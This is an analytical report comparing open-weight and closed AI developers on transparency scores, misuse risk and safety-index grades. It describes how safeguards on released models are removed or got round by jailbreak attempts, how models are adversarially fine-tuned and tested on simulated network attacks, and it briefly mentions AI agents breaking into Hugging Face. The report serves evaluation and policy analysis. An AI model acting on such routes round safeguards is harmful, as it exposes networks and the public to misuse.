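Training compute can be estimated with the rule C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of weights the model uses at a time, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. IBM's Granite 3.0 model has about 8 billion weights and trained on 12 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 5.8 × 10²³ operations, close to IBM's own estimate of 5.66 × 10²³. For Llama 4 Maverick, with 17 billion active weights and about 22 trillion tokens, the rule gives roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴. That figure excludes the compute used for Meta's experiments and for the larger model that Maverick learned to imitate. An outsider can find the number of weights in the downloaded files but has to get the number of training tokens from the developer.

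Other facts can't be learned from the weights, such as whether the data centre ran on coal or wind, how well data workers were paid, how many people use the model, and what went wrong after release. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines how well 13 organisations document such things in public. The practices it covers include sharing usage information and reporting incidents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Partnership on AI is concerned that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly have companies disclose information in private, which does nothing for public trust.

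### Five open developers and eight closed ones

Wan and colleagues found that in 2025 the five companies with open-weight flagships scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones, overall and in all three parts of the index. The largest gap was in the upstream part, which covers what goes into a model. Open developers also scored higher on average in 2023 and 2024, and an open developer ranked first in every edition.

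The averages conceal a split. The means and medians below are arithmetic from the published scores.

| Flagship model | Companies and scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 50.0 | 32 |
| Closed | Writer 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18, xAI 14, Midjourney 14 | 34.9 | 37 |

Open developers' mean score is 15 points higher than closed developers', but their median is five points lower. IBM and AI21 Labs raise the open developers' mean, averaging 81 while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30. Without IBM, the open developers' lead in the mean shrinks to about four points. Without IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, the three companies that score far above the rest, the means are nearly equal, at 29.7 for open developers and 29.6 for closed ones.

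A lead of 15 points could also easily arise by chance in a group this small. Of the 1,287 ways to choose five companies out of 13, 199 (about 15 per cent) give the chosen five a lead over the other eight at least as large as the open developers had. The 13 companies are not a random sample, so this is only a rough guide, but it is a reason not to rely much on the average.

The results for particular groups of questions are more informative. This table gives the percentage of available points that each set of companies earned, again calculated from Wan and colleagues' results.

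| Group of questions | All five open developers | DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba | Eight closed developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model information | 80 | 75 | 13 |
| Model access | 60 | 50 | 28 |
| Data acquisition | 52 | 22 | 18 |
| Data properties | 32 | 20 | 5 |
| Compute | 40 | 26 | 17 |
| Risks | 40 | 13 | 28 |
| Model safeguards | 32 | 7 | 40 |
| Usage data | 20 | 0 | 28 |
| Impact | 34 | 5 | 25 |
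| Monitoring after release | 40 | 10 | 45 |

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba score far higher than the closed developers on model information, but anyone could get much of that information by downloading their models. They also score slightly higher on data and computing power, which is better evidence that open developers are more transparent, because the weights reveal little about either. For example, all three disclosed the size of their training data, while Writer was the only closed developer to do so. A company that publishes weights may therefore be somewhat more willing to say how it made them.

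That willingness doesn't extend to safety. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba disclosed much less about risks, safeguards and monitoring than the closed developers did. Because people can download their models and run them elsewhere, these companies have some excuse for knowing little about usage. They have less excuse for saying little about risks and safeguards, since those questions mostly concern work done before release. A safety panel that gave them credit for transparency because they release weights would be rewarding something other than safety disclosure.

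### Llama 4 and Granite 3.3

Meta and IBM both released the weights of the models that the FMTI team assessed, and both wrote their own reports, so neither factor explains why IBM scored 64 points higher. Their answers to ten of the questions show how much a developer can choose to disclose beyond the weights. The IBM column is based mainly on Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*.

| Subject | Meta on Llama 4 | IBM on Granite 3.3 |
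|---|---|---|
| Weights | Released | Released |
| Size of training data | About 40 trillion tokens for Scout, 22 trillion for Maverick | 12 trillion tokens |
| Largest public datasets | Not named | Five, including FineWeb and StarCoderData |
| Sources of licensed data | Not named | OntoChem, Webhose, IEEE and Scale |
| New data made by people | Not disclosed | States that it acquired none |
| Models used to make synthetic data | Not disclosed | Five named models |
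| How it processed the data | Not disclosed | Eight steps, with their purposes and tools |
| Languages in the data | No proportions | 80% English, 2.3% French, 2.1% Spanish and others |
| Computing power for training | 7.38 million hours of chip time | 5.66 × 10²³ operations |
| Code to train the model | Not released | Released |

IBM and Meta both earned the points for weights and data size, but only IBM earned the other eight. On the 34 upstream questions, IBM earned every point and Meta earned seven. Stanford HAI says IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and the only one to give an outside body, such as an auditor, access to the data.

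IBM also said in one of its answers that two of the five models it used to make synthetic data were Mistral's open Mixtral models. Nobody could have learned this from the Mixtral weights themselves.

IBM's score slightly overstates its transparency. IBM earned five of its 12 points for data acquisition by saying that a question did not apply, because it had not trained on customers' prompts or acquired new data made by people. The rules allow this, and a clear "none" is useful to know. But IBM also lists Scale among its licensors, and the FMTI team's notes give Scale as an example of a company that might supply such data. IBM's answer is consistent only if the data from Scale already existed. IBM also gave the computing power used for Granite 3.0 rather than for Granite 3.3, the model under assessment.

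Meta's score is slightly harsh. It got no point for energy use because it reported each chip's power in watts instead of the total energy, although readers can multiply its 700 watts by 7.38 million hours to get about 5,200 megawatt-hours. It also got no point for computing power because it reported hours of chip time instead of the number of operations. Meta earned a point for its carbon emissions, which it put at 1,999 tonnes before counting its purchases of clean energy. Only IBM and Writer also disclosed anything about their environmental impact. More generous scoring of units would have given Meta only two or three more points, leaving it about 60 behind IBM.

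### What Meta stopped disclosing after Llama 2

Meta also disclosed less about Llama 4 than it had about Llama 2, although it released the weights of both. Wan and colleagues give five examples of information that Meta provided in the 2024 edition and withdrew, at least in part, in 2025:

- the kinds of content it wanted the model to restrict, such as help with crime, hateful material and unqualified medical advice
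- the instructions it gave to people who created training data
- the stages of training
- the aim of each stage
- the number of chips it used, which was 16,000 for Llama 2 (for Llama 4, it gave only the type of chip and the total hours)

The most likely cause of these losses is that Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. Such a report takes time to write and gives information to competitors, and a company can put a model online without one. The new wording of the 2025 questions can't explain most of the losses, because Meta's 2025 entries for the instructions and both questions about stages are "Not disclosed", which would have failed under any wording.

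Many of Meta's other lost points had more to do with changes to the questions. The 2025 edition included its first questions about the cost of building the model, how the team was organised and how the company handled oversight, and Meta earned nothing on these subjects. It also replaced general questions about safeguards with stricter ones about safeguards added in the later stages of training. Meta's answer described Llama Guard, a separate filter that checks a model's inputs and outputs. That is relevant to safety, but it didn't answer the new question.

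If Meta lost one point for each of the five withdrawals, the withdrawals account for five of the 29 points it lost. The number may be higher, because Wan and colleagues give these five as examples and don't claim the list is complete. Even five show that a developer can keep releasing weights while telling the public less about how it made them.

### Business customers and self-written reports

A company's transparency score seems to depend more on who its customers are than on whether it releases its weights. Wan and colleagues class four of the 13 companies as selling mainly to businesses, because they offer an API but no consumer app. Grouping the companies by both customers and release policy gives these average scores, again calculated from the individual scores.

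| Main customers | Open-weight flagship | Closed flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 80.5 (IBM and AI21 Labs) | 55.5 (Writer and Amazon) |
| Consumers, or both | 29.7 (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) | 28.0 (the other six) |

Among companies that serve consumers, releasing weights makes almost no difference to the average score. Among those that sell to businesses, open developers score much higher on average, but with only two companies in each group, this could easily be due to chance. In every case, the gap between consumer and business companies is larger than the gap between open and closed developers.

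One plausible reason is that businesses that build products on a model take on some of its risks. A bank, for example, may want to know whether the training data included pirated books, while someone asking a chatbot for a recipe is unlikely to care. IBM treats disclosure as a selling point. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, Heiko Ludwig, who manages data platforms for Granite, describes the company's pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made". But Amazon also has business customers and scored only 39, so having them doesn't guarantee openness.

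Companies may also disclose less because they have more to lose. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from naming their data, and that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. IBM's Granite 3.3 is small compared with Llama 4, and IBM might disclose less if it were competing to build the world's most capable model.

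Another explanation is that some companies wrote their own reports. Those seven averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the FMTI team compiled averaged 25. Companies have information that researchers can't find online. On 59 per cent of the upstream questions, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point.

But the companies that wrote reports may also have already been more open. On the six questions that depend on something already public, such as a change log, they averaged 4.6 points, while the others averaged 3.5. Writing a report doesn't create a change log, so part of the gap probably reflects a real difference in openness. Meta is the clearest evidence that writing a report isn't enough, since it wrote its own and scored 31, behind Anthropic and DeepSeek, for which the researchers did the initial work.

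### How to test the effect of a release

Thirteen companies are enough to show that openness and transparency don't always go together, but too few to show how much releasing weights adds to a developer's transparency after controlling for customers, reporting and competition.

Companies that switched between open and closed models provide a better comparison, and the index includes two. AI21 Labs went from Jurassic-2, a closed model, in 2024 to the open-weight Jamba 1.6 in 2025. It stopped disclosing the size of its training data, its computing power, its energy use and its carbon emissions, and its score fell from 75 to 66. Mistral went from an open model to a closed one, and its upstream score fell from 15 to zero. Only Mistral's fall fits the idea that openness encourages disclosure, but the questions changed between the two editions, and Mistral also stopped writing its own report.

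A cleaner test would score an open and a closed model from the same developer in the same edition, such as Google's Gemma and Gemini, or OpenAI's gpt-oss and one of its closed models. Researchers would leave out questions that anyone could answer from the weights, and questions about the whole company, such as how it protects whistleblowers, because the answers would be the same for both models. If the open models still scored higher for disclosure about data, computing power and risk testing, that would be good evidence that releasing weights leads developers to disclose other things.

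Developers tend to release the weights of their weaker models, about which they may have fewer secrets to protect. Meta's Muse Spark partly avoids this problem because Meta kept the series closed at first. The FMTI team could compare what Meta disclosed about it before and after the October release of weights.

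## Whether releasing weights adds to the risk of serious misuse

Releasing a model's weights adds to serious misuse only if the model is capable enough to help and people couldn't get similar help elsewhere. There is now good evidence that safeguards on released models are weak and that the models are becoming more capable, but much less evidence on how much harm has followed.

### How well safeguards hold up

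Some open models are easy to misuse even before anyone removes their safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026 and was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than American models did. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it did not try removing the safeguards.

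Attackers can get past a model's safeguards even when they can't alter its weights. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 per cent. A closed provider might notice the failed attempts, but the developer of an open-weight model wouldn't see those made on a private copy.

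### Filtering the training data

A developer might get more durable protection by never training the model on dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this for biology. The team came from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford University. The original idea was Stella Biderman's, and she had signed Mozilla's statement in favour of openness, so this safety measure came partly from supporters of open models.

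The team trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched every document for terms taken from papers on risky biology. In the stricter version, the team removed every document with at least two of these terms, 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In the milder version, a small AI classifier rechecked flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

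To avoid working with real weapons information, the team tested the models on harmless biology questions that indicate related dangerous knowledge. The standard multiple-choice version was too easy to guess, since always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a harder version in which a model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

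The team then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. Earlier protections, added after the main training, typically failed within a few hundred steps, or small adjustments of the weights. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think an attacker's main difficulty may be finding good training material. The text collections and test questions for their experiment reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and material on actual weapons should be harder to obtain. But they did not measure how much of it an attacker would need.

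Filtering didn't stop the models from using information that someone supplied. On 1,000 new questions, the filtered models did well when given a summary of the relevant paper, which a connected search engine might also provide. A second technique, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous subjects, reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model that depends on a search tool probably adds little risk, because people can search for themselves. That seems right for simple facts, but a more capable model might also help a novice apply the results.

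The team also tried training the models on false biology, but this worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects.

Filtering training data probably works best for precise knowledge that appears in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why it worked for biology when other researchers had found it unreliable against toxic language. If they are right, it may work less well for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Their models were also small and had not been trained to follow instructions, so the results may not carry over to a model like Mistral Large 3.

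The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering can be ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added later, though it may also remove useful abilities. Stephen Casper co-led the *Deep Ignorance* study and helped write the report, so this endorsement is not fully independent. The report still lists the real-world effectiveness of such techniques as a key gap in the evidence. The AI Safety Index makes an exception for tamper-resistant safeguards, and filtering looks like a promising way for open developers to qualify, at least in biology.

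### The limits of OpenAI's tests

A developer can also test how dangerous a particular model could become if someone set out to misuse it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open-weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI deliberately made versions of gpt-oss more dangerous. These versions still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below the "High" level in both biology and cybersecurity.

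This was reassuring about gpt-oss in August 2025, but open models have improved since. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single capability score. gpt-oss scored 141, o3 scored 147, and Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 152. The margins of error for o3 and Kimi K2.6 overlap, and a higher general score doesn't prove that a model is more dangerous in biology. But developers can no longer assume that an open model will be weaker than o3, so each strong new model needs its own tests.

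### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI measures the gap between open and closed models by how many months ago the best closed models were about as good as today's best open ones. Kimi K2.6 scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model Google released five months earlier. Since January 2026 the average lag has been four months, or 8 points on the index, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI put it at three months.

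In cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AISI in July 2026, put the overall lag of open models at four to seven months. The lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks required some technical background, and the hardest required the knowledge of an expert with at least ten years' experience. The models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

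A more recent estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag at six to seven months.

| Source and date | What it measured | Open model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Best available | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best available | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
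| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Over 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro's result in the network attack doesn't fit AISI's headline range very well. The model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from fewer tests.

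The true gap could be larger or smaller than these figures. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Interconnects, an AI research newsletter, points out that CAISI and Epoch AI both test models in simple set-ups, without the programming tools that models are trained to work with.

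A model's price, as well as its ability, matters for misuse. At advertised prices, one full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal could afford about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus 4.5, although each attempt would be less likely to get far.

The July lag figures for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro compare them with closed models released by February 2026. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and open models may take longer to match them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives early evidence from Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was tested on the same simulated network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2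 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. A real network might be harder to attack, since the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes published their assessment on 23 July, shortly before the planned release of the weights, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot released them.

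All these government tests focused on Chinese models, so they are only indirect evidence about Meta and Mistral. If Mistral Large 3 is worse at hacking than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, a criminal looking for an open model gains little from Mistral's release. A safety panel would need to know whether it is worse before marking Mistral down for adding risk.

### What a short lag means for attackers and defenders

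A short lag is a reason for caution because it gives defenders little time. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Four months may be enough for a software company to fix its main product, but probably not for a hospital to replace its old equipment.

Some defenders have even less time. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, they may publish the corrected code before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A better closed model could presumably do the same, but its provider would have some chance of noticing.

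However, any lag also means that closed models of similar ability are already in use when the open one is released. Four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated network attack before Kimi K3 did. Defenders have had months to work with such models, and the developer of an open model can see how criminals have used them before deciding whether to release the weights. The release then mainly adds misuse that closed providers would have blocked or deterred.

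The better closed providers' safeguards work, the more releasing weights adds to the risk of serious misuse. Critics of open release therefore weaken their case when they stress how often closed models' safeguards fail. Supporters do the same when they praise closed providers for catching criminals.

Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, which a hospital can't do. The attacking agents ran on a closed developer's models, so keeping weights private doesn't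 prevent every serious incident.

### The record of misuse

Most of the well-documented cases of serious misuse involve closed models, including the 2025 break-ins in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code. Lawfare reports OALABS Research's finding that a single hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) covers misuse that OpenAI reported, such as Russian-speaking groups trying to improve parts of their malware.

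These groups were mostly adding AI to methods they already used. Google's threat analysts looked at activity in late 2025 and had not yet seen state-linked hackers or propagandists gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat. Both accounts describe 2025, so they don't cover what criminals have done with the much stronger models of 2026.

Evidence on open models is less specific. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* says criminals gained "commoditized access to open-source AI technologies" in the first half of 2026. Flashpoint, which monitors criminal forums and chat channels, counted over 22 million posts discussing or advertising AI for criminal purposes. But that total doesn't measure attacks and isn't limited to open models. Before Kimi K3 came out, Lawfare judged that open models were speeding up the work of expert hackers but could not yet run whole campaigns by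 themselves.

Skill still seems to limit what criminals can do with any model. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* found that most people on crime forums ask AI models for malware as if they were typing into a search engine. The developer of VoidLink, which the digest calls the first documented case of truly advanced malware produced by AI, had deep knowledge of security. Removing the safeguards from an open model wouldn't give a novice that knowledge, although a better model might make up for some of what the novice lacks.

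The published figures for biology concern potential misuse. A summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 per cent of those are fully open source. Only 3 per cent of 375 such tools have any safeguards. These are specialised biological tools, so the figures give a safety panel little evidence about the general-purpose models that Meta and Mistral release.

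The public record probably understates the misuse of open models, because nobody keeps central logs of how downloaded copies are used. Suppose criminals run 100 serious campaigns with closed models and 100 with open ones. If providers find 30 of the closed-model campaigns in their own logs, and outside investigators find only 3 of the open-model ones, the public record will contain ten times as many cases involving closed models, even though the true numbers are equal.

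Closed models may also attract more criminals because they are better and need no special hardware. The hacker who attacked 14 companies used two closed models despite their safeguards. But one case is weak evidence of what most criminals prefer, and that preference could change as open models improve.

### Where experts agree

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the best available guide to expert opinion on these questions. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. Its writers included Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 case against releasing highly capable models, and Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who proposed the marginal-risk method. Any point this group agrees on is unlikely to reflect only one side's view.

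Releasing weights benefits research, but the safeguards on released models are weak. Although developers can't recall weights, hosting sites can take a model down. This deters many casual users, but determined people can find another copy or keep the one they have.

They also think the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the added risk if it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. To avoid catastrophic harm, they say, developers should test a model before release as closed developers do, and also test what it could do after someone has altered it. They don't estimate how much harm open models have caused. They say that criminal uses of AI in general are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

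Keeping weights private protects against misuse only as long as nobody steals them. No confirmed public case of stolen weights was known as of December 2025, but AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Criminals who stole weights from a closed developer with poor security could get a more capable model than any open developer has published.

### Which measurements would settle the question

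Safeguards on released models can be removed, and some open models can carry out parts of a serious cyberattack. The claim that releases have increased serious misuse is still an inference from those facts. The inference is reasonable for cybersecurity, where Kimi K3 has completed a full simulated attack, but weaker for biology, where much of the public evidence comes from question-and-answer tests.

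Most of these tests measure what a model can do by itself, but a better test of added risk would measure what people can do with its help. Researchers could randomly divide novices into three groups and give them the same difficult but harmless laboratory or security task. One group would use a search engine, another would also have a closed model with its normal safeguards, and the third would have an open model with its safeguards removed. The difference between the closed-model and open-model groups would show how much the open model adds for people who can already use a closed one.

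Such a trial would be expensive. If 10 per cent of people succeeded with the closed model and 20 per cent with the open one, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. They would also have to repeat the trial as models improved.

A trial would be most useful for biological weapons, where nobody should wait for real cases. For cybercrime, police could collect direct evidence by recording which AI models they find on hackers' seized computers and which AI services the hackers had used. They would need to analyse cases that began with a tip from an AI provider separately, since those cases would overstate how often hackers use closed models. These records would still leave out criminals who are never caught, but they would not depend on AI companies' logs.

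## How much the treatment of weights moves a company's grade

Releasing a model's weights has a small direct effect on a company's result in both the FMTI and the AI Safety Index, and it doesn't explain why Meta did better than Mistral. Neither rating publishes a figure for this effect, so the estimates below are calculated from the published scores and grades. The effect is fairly easy to estimate for the FMTI because every question is worth one point. For the AI Safety Index, we can only set limits on it, because each reviewer decides how much an indicator counts and the Future of Life Institute has not published those decisions.

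### The FMTI's one point for open weights

In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave five companies one point each for open weights. Without that point, IBM would have 94 points, AI21 Labs 65, DeepSeek 31, Meta 30 and Alibaba 25. The ranking would not change, because even Alibaba, the lowest-scoring of the five, would still be seven points ahead of Mistral.

Releasing weights also makes it easier to earn the two points for describing a model's basic properties and architecture, and all five companies earned both. Removing those points as well would lower each company's score by three in total and leave the order the same. The order would not change until each of the five lost eight points, which would tie Alibaba with Mistral on 18.

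Raising the value of a release would change the ranking much sooner. Meta scores 30 points without the question about weights, which is worth one point. It would pass OpenAI, on 35, if that question were worth 6 points, and Anthropic, on 46, if it were worth 17. Artificial Analysis's openness rating gives a full release 22 per cent of the maximum score. If the FMTI used the same share, the question would be worth about 28 points on top of the other 99, and all five open developers would finish above Anthropic.

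### Mistral's switch to a closed model

Mistral's FMTI score fell 37 points. One way to estimate how much of that came from its switch to a closed model is to give it the points that open developers typically earned. The questions about model information and model access, which are easier to satisfy when a developer releases its weights, are worth eight points. The five open developers averaged 5.6 of these and Mistral earned one, so matching their average would have added about 4.6 points. Full marks would have added seven, raising Mistral's score to 25, one point below Alibaba's.

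Another way to estimate the effect is to compare Mistral with DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to Stanford CRFM (2025), the FMTI team prepared the reports for all three companies. The open-weight models it assessed for DeepSeek and Alibaba, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, scored 32 and 26. If openness were the only difference between these companies and Mistral, opening its flagship's weights would have raised Mistral's score by 8 to 14 points. That estimate is probably too high, since the companies also differ in how much they choose to disclose.

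By these estimates, the switch accounts for between 5 and 14 of the 37 points Mistral lost. Even by the highest estimate, Mistral would have lost 23 points with an open flagship. Fifteen of its lost points were for questions about data, computing power and other inputs, which people mostly can't answer by downloading a model.

### The limits in the AI Safety Index

The indicator on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning is one of nine in the Current Harms domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. Its effect on that score is:

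change in overall score = s × (g₁ − g₀) / 6

Here s is the share of the domain that reviewers give to this indicator, and g₀ and g₁ are the grade points they would give the company for it before and after a change. The largest possible change is from an F (0) to an A+ (4.3).

If all nine indicators counted equally, s would be 1/9 and the largest change would be 4.3/54, or about 0.08. If reviewers had graded the whole domain on this indicator alone, s would be 1 and the largest change would be 4.3/6, or about 0.72.

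Three companies had released the weights of their frontier models. The table shows what their scores would have been if reviewers had given them the highest mark for fine-tuning safeguards.

| Company | Published score | If the nine indicators count equally | If this indicator decides the whole domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.88 | up to 0.96 | up to 1.31 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | up to 0.55 | up to 1.07 |
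| Mistral | 0.33 | up to 0.41 | up to 1.05 |

In the last column, Z.ai and DeepSeek gain less than 0.72 because they already had some points in Current Harms. The Future of Life Institute rounds letter grades down, so Z.ai's C- in the domain means an average of at least 1.7. An A+ would add at most 2.6 points to that average, or 0.43 to the overall score. Mistral got an F, which covers anything below 0.7, so its gain could also be smaller than the table shows.

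With equal shares, no company's rank would change. DeepSeek would still be behind xAI, on 0.65, and Mistral would still be last. But Z.ai is only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, so a slightly harsher view of Z.ai's release could have reversed their order.

Even at the limit, Mistral would be well behind Meta's 1.32, but it would pass Alibaba and xAI, and its grade would rise from an F to a D. Mistral needs another 0.37 to reach the 0.7 required for a D-, so the indicator would have to make up just over half of the domain. A reviewer who thought publishing weights was reckless might have given the indicator that much importance, but the panel's average would have had to be that high.

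### Other ways a release can affect the safety grade

These limits assume that reviewers considered released weights only under the fine-tuning indicator, but they could also have considered them elsewhere, sometimes in the company's favour. For example, one of the two items under user privacy is whether users can host a model privately. If that item counted for half of the indicator, it would be worth up to 0.04 overall, half as much as the fine-tuning indicator under equal shares.

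The indicator on major safety incidents may also favour open-weight developers, because misuse of a downloaded model is harder to trace. The Future of Life Institute lists several violent crimes in which suspects allegedly used ChatGPT. For the companies that released their frontier weights, it lists an unsecured database and cyberattacks at DeepSeek, excessive data collection by Z.ai and the theft of source code from Mistral. None of these cases involves misuse of a downloaded model.

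Military use could count against a release. An army can run a downloaded model without a contract or the developer's knowledge. There is evidence that Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms maker, used DeepSeek's technology in an autonomous vehicle, and that Chinese military hospitals used its models. An American official has also claimed that DeepSeek gave the military access to more than its open models. A fair reviewer would separate what DeepSeek supplied from what anyone could have downloaded.

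If a reviewer also marked companies down in Risk Assessment or Existential Safety for releasing weights, the total effect could exceed 0.72. But the institute's summaries of the reviewers' comments don't mention released weights for Current Harms or any of the other five domains.

### Open and closed companies by domain

If reviewers had strongly penalised releases under the fine-tuning indicator, open companies should have done especially badly in Current Harms. The averages below are approximate because they use the lowest number of points for each published letter grade.

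| Domain | Three companies with released frontier weights | Six companies with closed frontier models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 0.00 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Current Harms | 0.80 | 1.52 | 0.72 |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.23 | 1.73 | 1.50 |
| Existential Safety | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Governance & Accountability | 0.00 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Information Sharing | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

The gap in Current Harms is about half the size of the gaps in Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Governance. Only Existential Safety, which six of the nine companies failed, has a smaller gap.

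Z.ai and xAI narrow the gap in Current Harms. Z.ai had published its frontier weights but got a C-, up from a D in December 2025. This was the same grade as Alibaba's and better than Meta's. xAI kept its frontier model closed but got an F, and reviewers criticised it because people had used Grok to generate sexualised images, including images of minors.

DeepSeek's overall score fell from 1.02 to 0.47 between those editions, and its grades in Risk Assessment and Governance both fell from D to F. It published its main models' weights throughout, so a change in release policy can't explain the fall, although the panel might have become stricter about releases.

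These comparisons cover only nine companies, and the closed group includes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have large safety teams and publish much more about their testing. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence about what caused the difference between open and closed companies, but they give little reason to think that the fine-tuning indicator produced most of it.

### Why Meta's grade rose

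Meta's case comes closest to a test of how a company's grade changes when it stops releasing the weights of its best model. In December 2025 its leading model was still the open-weight Llama 4, and by July 2026 it was the closed Muse Spark. The earlier grades in this table come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
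| Risk Assessment | D | D+ |
| Current Harms | D+ | D- |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | C- |
| Existential Safety | F | F |
| Governance & Accountability | D | D+ |
| Information Sharing | D- | D+ |
| Overall | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |

Meta's grade fell in Current Harms, the only domain that includes the fine-tuning indicator. If nothing else had changed, closing the weights of its flagship model should have raised that grade. If the domain's nine indicators counted equally, moving from the worst to the best mark for fine-tuning would have raised the domain average by 4.3/9, or about 0.48 points. Other evidence must have outweighed any such gain. The lower domain grade reduced Meta's overall score by between 0.05 and 0.17 points.

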